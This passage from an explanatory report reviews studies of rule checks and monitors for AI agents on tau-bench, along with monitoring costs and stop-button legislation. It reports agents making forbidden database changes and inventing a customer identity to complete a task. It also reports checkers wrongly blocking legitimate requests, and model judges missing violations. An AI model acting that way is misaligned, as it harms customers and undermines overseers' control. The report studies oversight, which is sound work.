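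The researchers tested the checks on the same tasks they had written them for, and they didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked just as well. Some of the improvement may have come from the explanation given with each rejection rather than from the block itself. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they ran that experiment only once, and the interval for the gain starts just above zero.

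### When a model did the checking

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports an experiment on the same benchmark, with 2,160 runs of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, that found no significant reduction in forbidden changes to the database. Without any checks, the agents made a forbidden change in 19.3 percent of airline runs and 0.8 percent of shop runs. With all the checks in place, the paired results imply a rate of about 17 percent for airline runs. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

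The checker was itself a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and it read a shortened copy of the conversation. The copy held the 20 most recent messages, each cut to 800 characters, or only eight messages if the total was still too long. In one shop run, a customer made a legitimate request to change an order. The agent had looked up the order and found it was still pending, but the shortened copy left that out. The checker rejected the change five times, and the harness ended the run. In another run, the copy no longer included the early messages in which the customer had proved their identity.

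Shop runs were more exposed to this fault because 59.4 percent of their tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5 percent for the airline. In the shop tasks with GPT-4.1, adding the checks turned 17 good outcomes into bad ones and 4 bad outcomes into good ones. This difference was also not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Im traced the fault in individual runs but didn't measure how much of the overall result it explains.

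Only the strictest of the three versions could block an action. Of the other two, one recorded the checker's objection and let the change go ahead, and the other did the same after two failed corrections.

### Blocking an action is not the same as finishing safely

Dantas and colleagues conclude in their survey that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself lead a system to complete tasks both correctly and safely. They rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it rests on one experiment, reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026).

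That experiment covered 2,970 runs on tau-bench with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one version, the agent acted directly. In the others, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each action before the harness carried it out. One reviewer had the written policy and the other only general guidance. A run counted as a safe success if the database ended in the right state and the agent broke no rules.

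| Model and tasks | Success, no reviewer | Success, reviewer with policy | Safe success, no reviewer | Safe success, reviewer with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The survey reports that blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks safely completed in most settings. The blocking does not explain this low rate, because safe success was just as rare without a reviewer. Overall success also hardly changed, so the reviewer had little effect on the agents' work, good or bad.

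Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one shop run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted the lookup, and the agent completed the task without establishing who the customer was.

The reviewer reportedly caught 94 percent of the rule-breaking proposals GPT-OSS-20B made in the shop, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Nearly all of that model's successful shop runs still contained a violation, so the reviewer must have let many through. Sah and colleagues set the harness to accept an action after three rejections, but only 28 runs reached that point, too few to explain the difference. They recommend replacing the reviewer's judgement with code that checks whether each identifier came from an earlier tool result.

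### Why the results differ

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im | Sah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks the action | Code | A small language model | The agent's own model |
| Evidence for the check | The request and the live database | A shortened conversation | The proposed action, judged from text |
| After a rejection | The agent must try something else | Only the strictest version blocks | The third rejected attempt goes ahead |
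| Main measure | Correct final database | Forbidden changes | Correct final database and no broken rule |

The quality of the evidence probably matters most. The code in the first study could look up whether a reservation qualified for cancellation, but Im's checker had to infer an order's status from text that sometimes didn't contain it.

Enforcement can also raise task success, but only if the forbidden action would have spoiled the task and the agent can find an allowed alternative. For example, cancelling the wrong reservation spoils the task, and the correct alternative is often to refuse. Blocking didn't help when agents couldn't find an alternative. On one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent was repeatedly blocked by the same check and failed all five attempts. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that supplies the alternative by making the model generate a permitted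 tool call in place of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's task score rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent and its compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent.

When there is little to prevent, checks can introduce more mistakes than they stop. The shop's tools already refuse many forbidden requests. When Reddy and colleagues added their own checks there, successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64, largely because of a programming error in one check.

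The studies also define success differently. When an agent reaches the right result using an invented identity, Reddy and colleagues count the run as a success, while Sah and colleagues count it as a failure. No study varied the checker, its evidence and the measure separately, so these explanations remain tentative. Running the exact checks on Im's agents would be a good test, because both experiments used tau2-bench.

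By these criteria, the backup rule is a good candidate for enforcement. Code can check it against the harness's own record, the database would otherwise carry out the deletion, and the agent has an obvious alternative, which is to make the backup.

### Measuring the effect on real work

Before enforcing a rule, an operator can estimate how often it would interrupt good work. For a few weeks, the harness records the actions the rule would have blocked but lets them through, and someone reviews each one. Reviewers would quickly notice a check like the one for baggage charges. This trial is safe only if another control prevents serious damage in the meantime, or if the agent works on a copy.

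The review should use the database's records rather than a model's judgment of the transcript. Im had people label 120 runs, and they confirmed 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change. A GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the transcripts passed all 11 because the conversations ended politely. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. When it was shown the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people judged entirely correct.

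A simple rule that compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did caught all 11 cases. An unexpected change was part of the definition of those cases, which makes the result less impressive. The rule missed 25 runs in which the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The operator therefore needs separate counts of forbidden actions, wrongly blocked actions and correctly finished tasks.

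Small effects take many runs to detect. With 250 runs of each version, Reddy and colleagues could only narrow the gain to between 4 and 21 points. A company that does one run a night would need most of a year to collect 250.

### What monitoring costs

Exact checks take almost no computation. Reddy and colleagues' checks made no model calls, and AgentSpec's rules took a few milliseconds. Having a model review every action takes far more. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the versions with a planner and a reviewer used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

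OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. The monitoring is required for training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company has not disclosed what share of its total compute this represents and does not intend to pass the cost on to customers. At 20 percent, monitoring half of a company's inference would add 10 percent to its total inference compute.

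OpenAI reduces the cost of monitoring by doing it in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers cost 5 percent as much as the work they monitor, an investigation costs three times as much as the work it examines, and 5 percent of the work needs investigating. Monitoring would then cost 5 + 0.05 × 300 = 20 percent as much as the work itself, while investigating everything would cost 300 percent. The staged approach relies on the classifiers, because the investigators never examine a problem that the classifiers miss.

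If monitoring the clean-up agent costs 20 percent as much as its 20-dollar nightly run, it would add 4 dollars a night, or 1,460 dollars a year. If a wrong deletion costs 20,000 dollars, the monitoring has to prevent at least one every 14 years to pay for itself. False trips, drills and staff time add further costs, which may well exceed the cost of the computing.

### What authorities ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that deletes old customer records would probably not count. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The article doesn't specify how quickly a system has to stop or how often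 anyone has to test it. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duty to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to IT Brew, the bill would require companies that build the most powerful systems to keep a technical means of stopping them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". IT Brew also asks who should have the authority to use such a switch when a company runs AI inside another firm's software. The vendor and the customer's head of IT could each have a claim, and a shutdown could interrupt services that other people depend on.

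Official advice on agents is more detailed but voluntary. According to a summary by the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), the five-country guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends restricting agents' access, introducing them in stages, reassessing them continuously as threats change, and maintaining rigorous monitoring, human oversight and explicit accountability. A company following this advice could start its clean-up agent with read-only access and grant permission to delete only after a successful stand-down drill.
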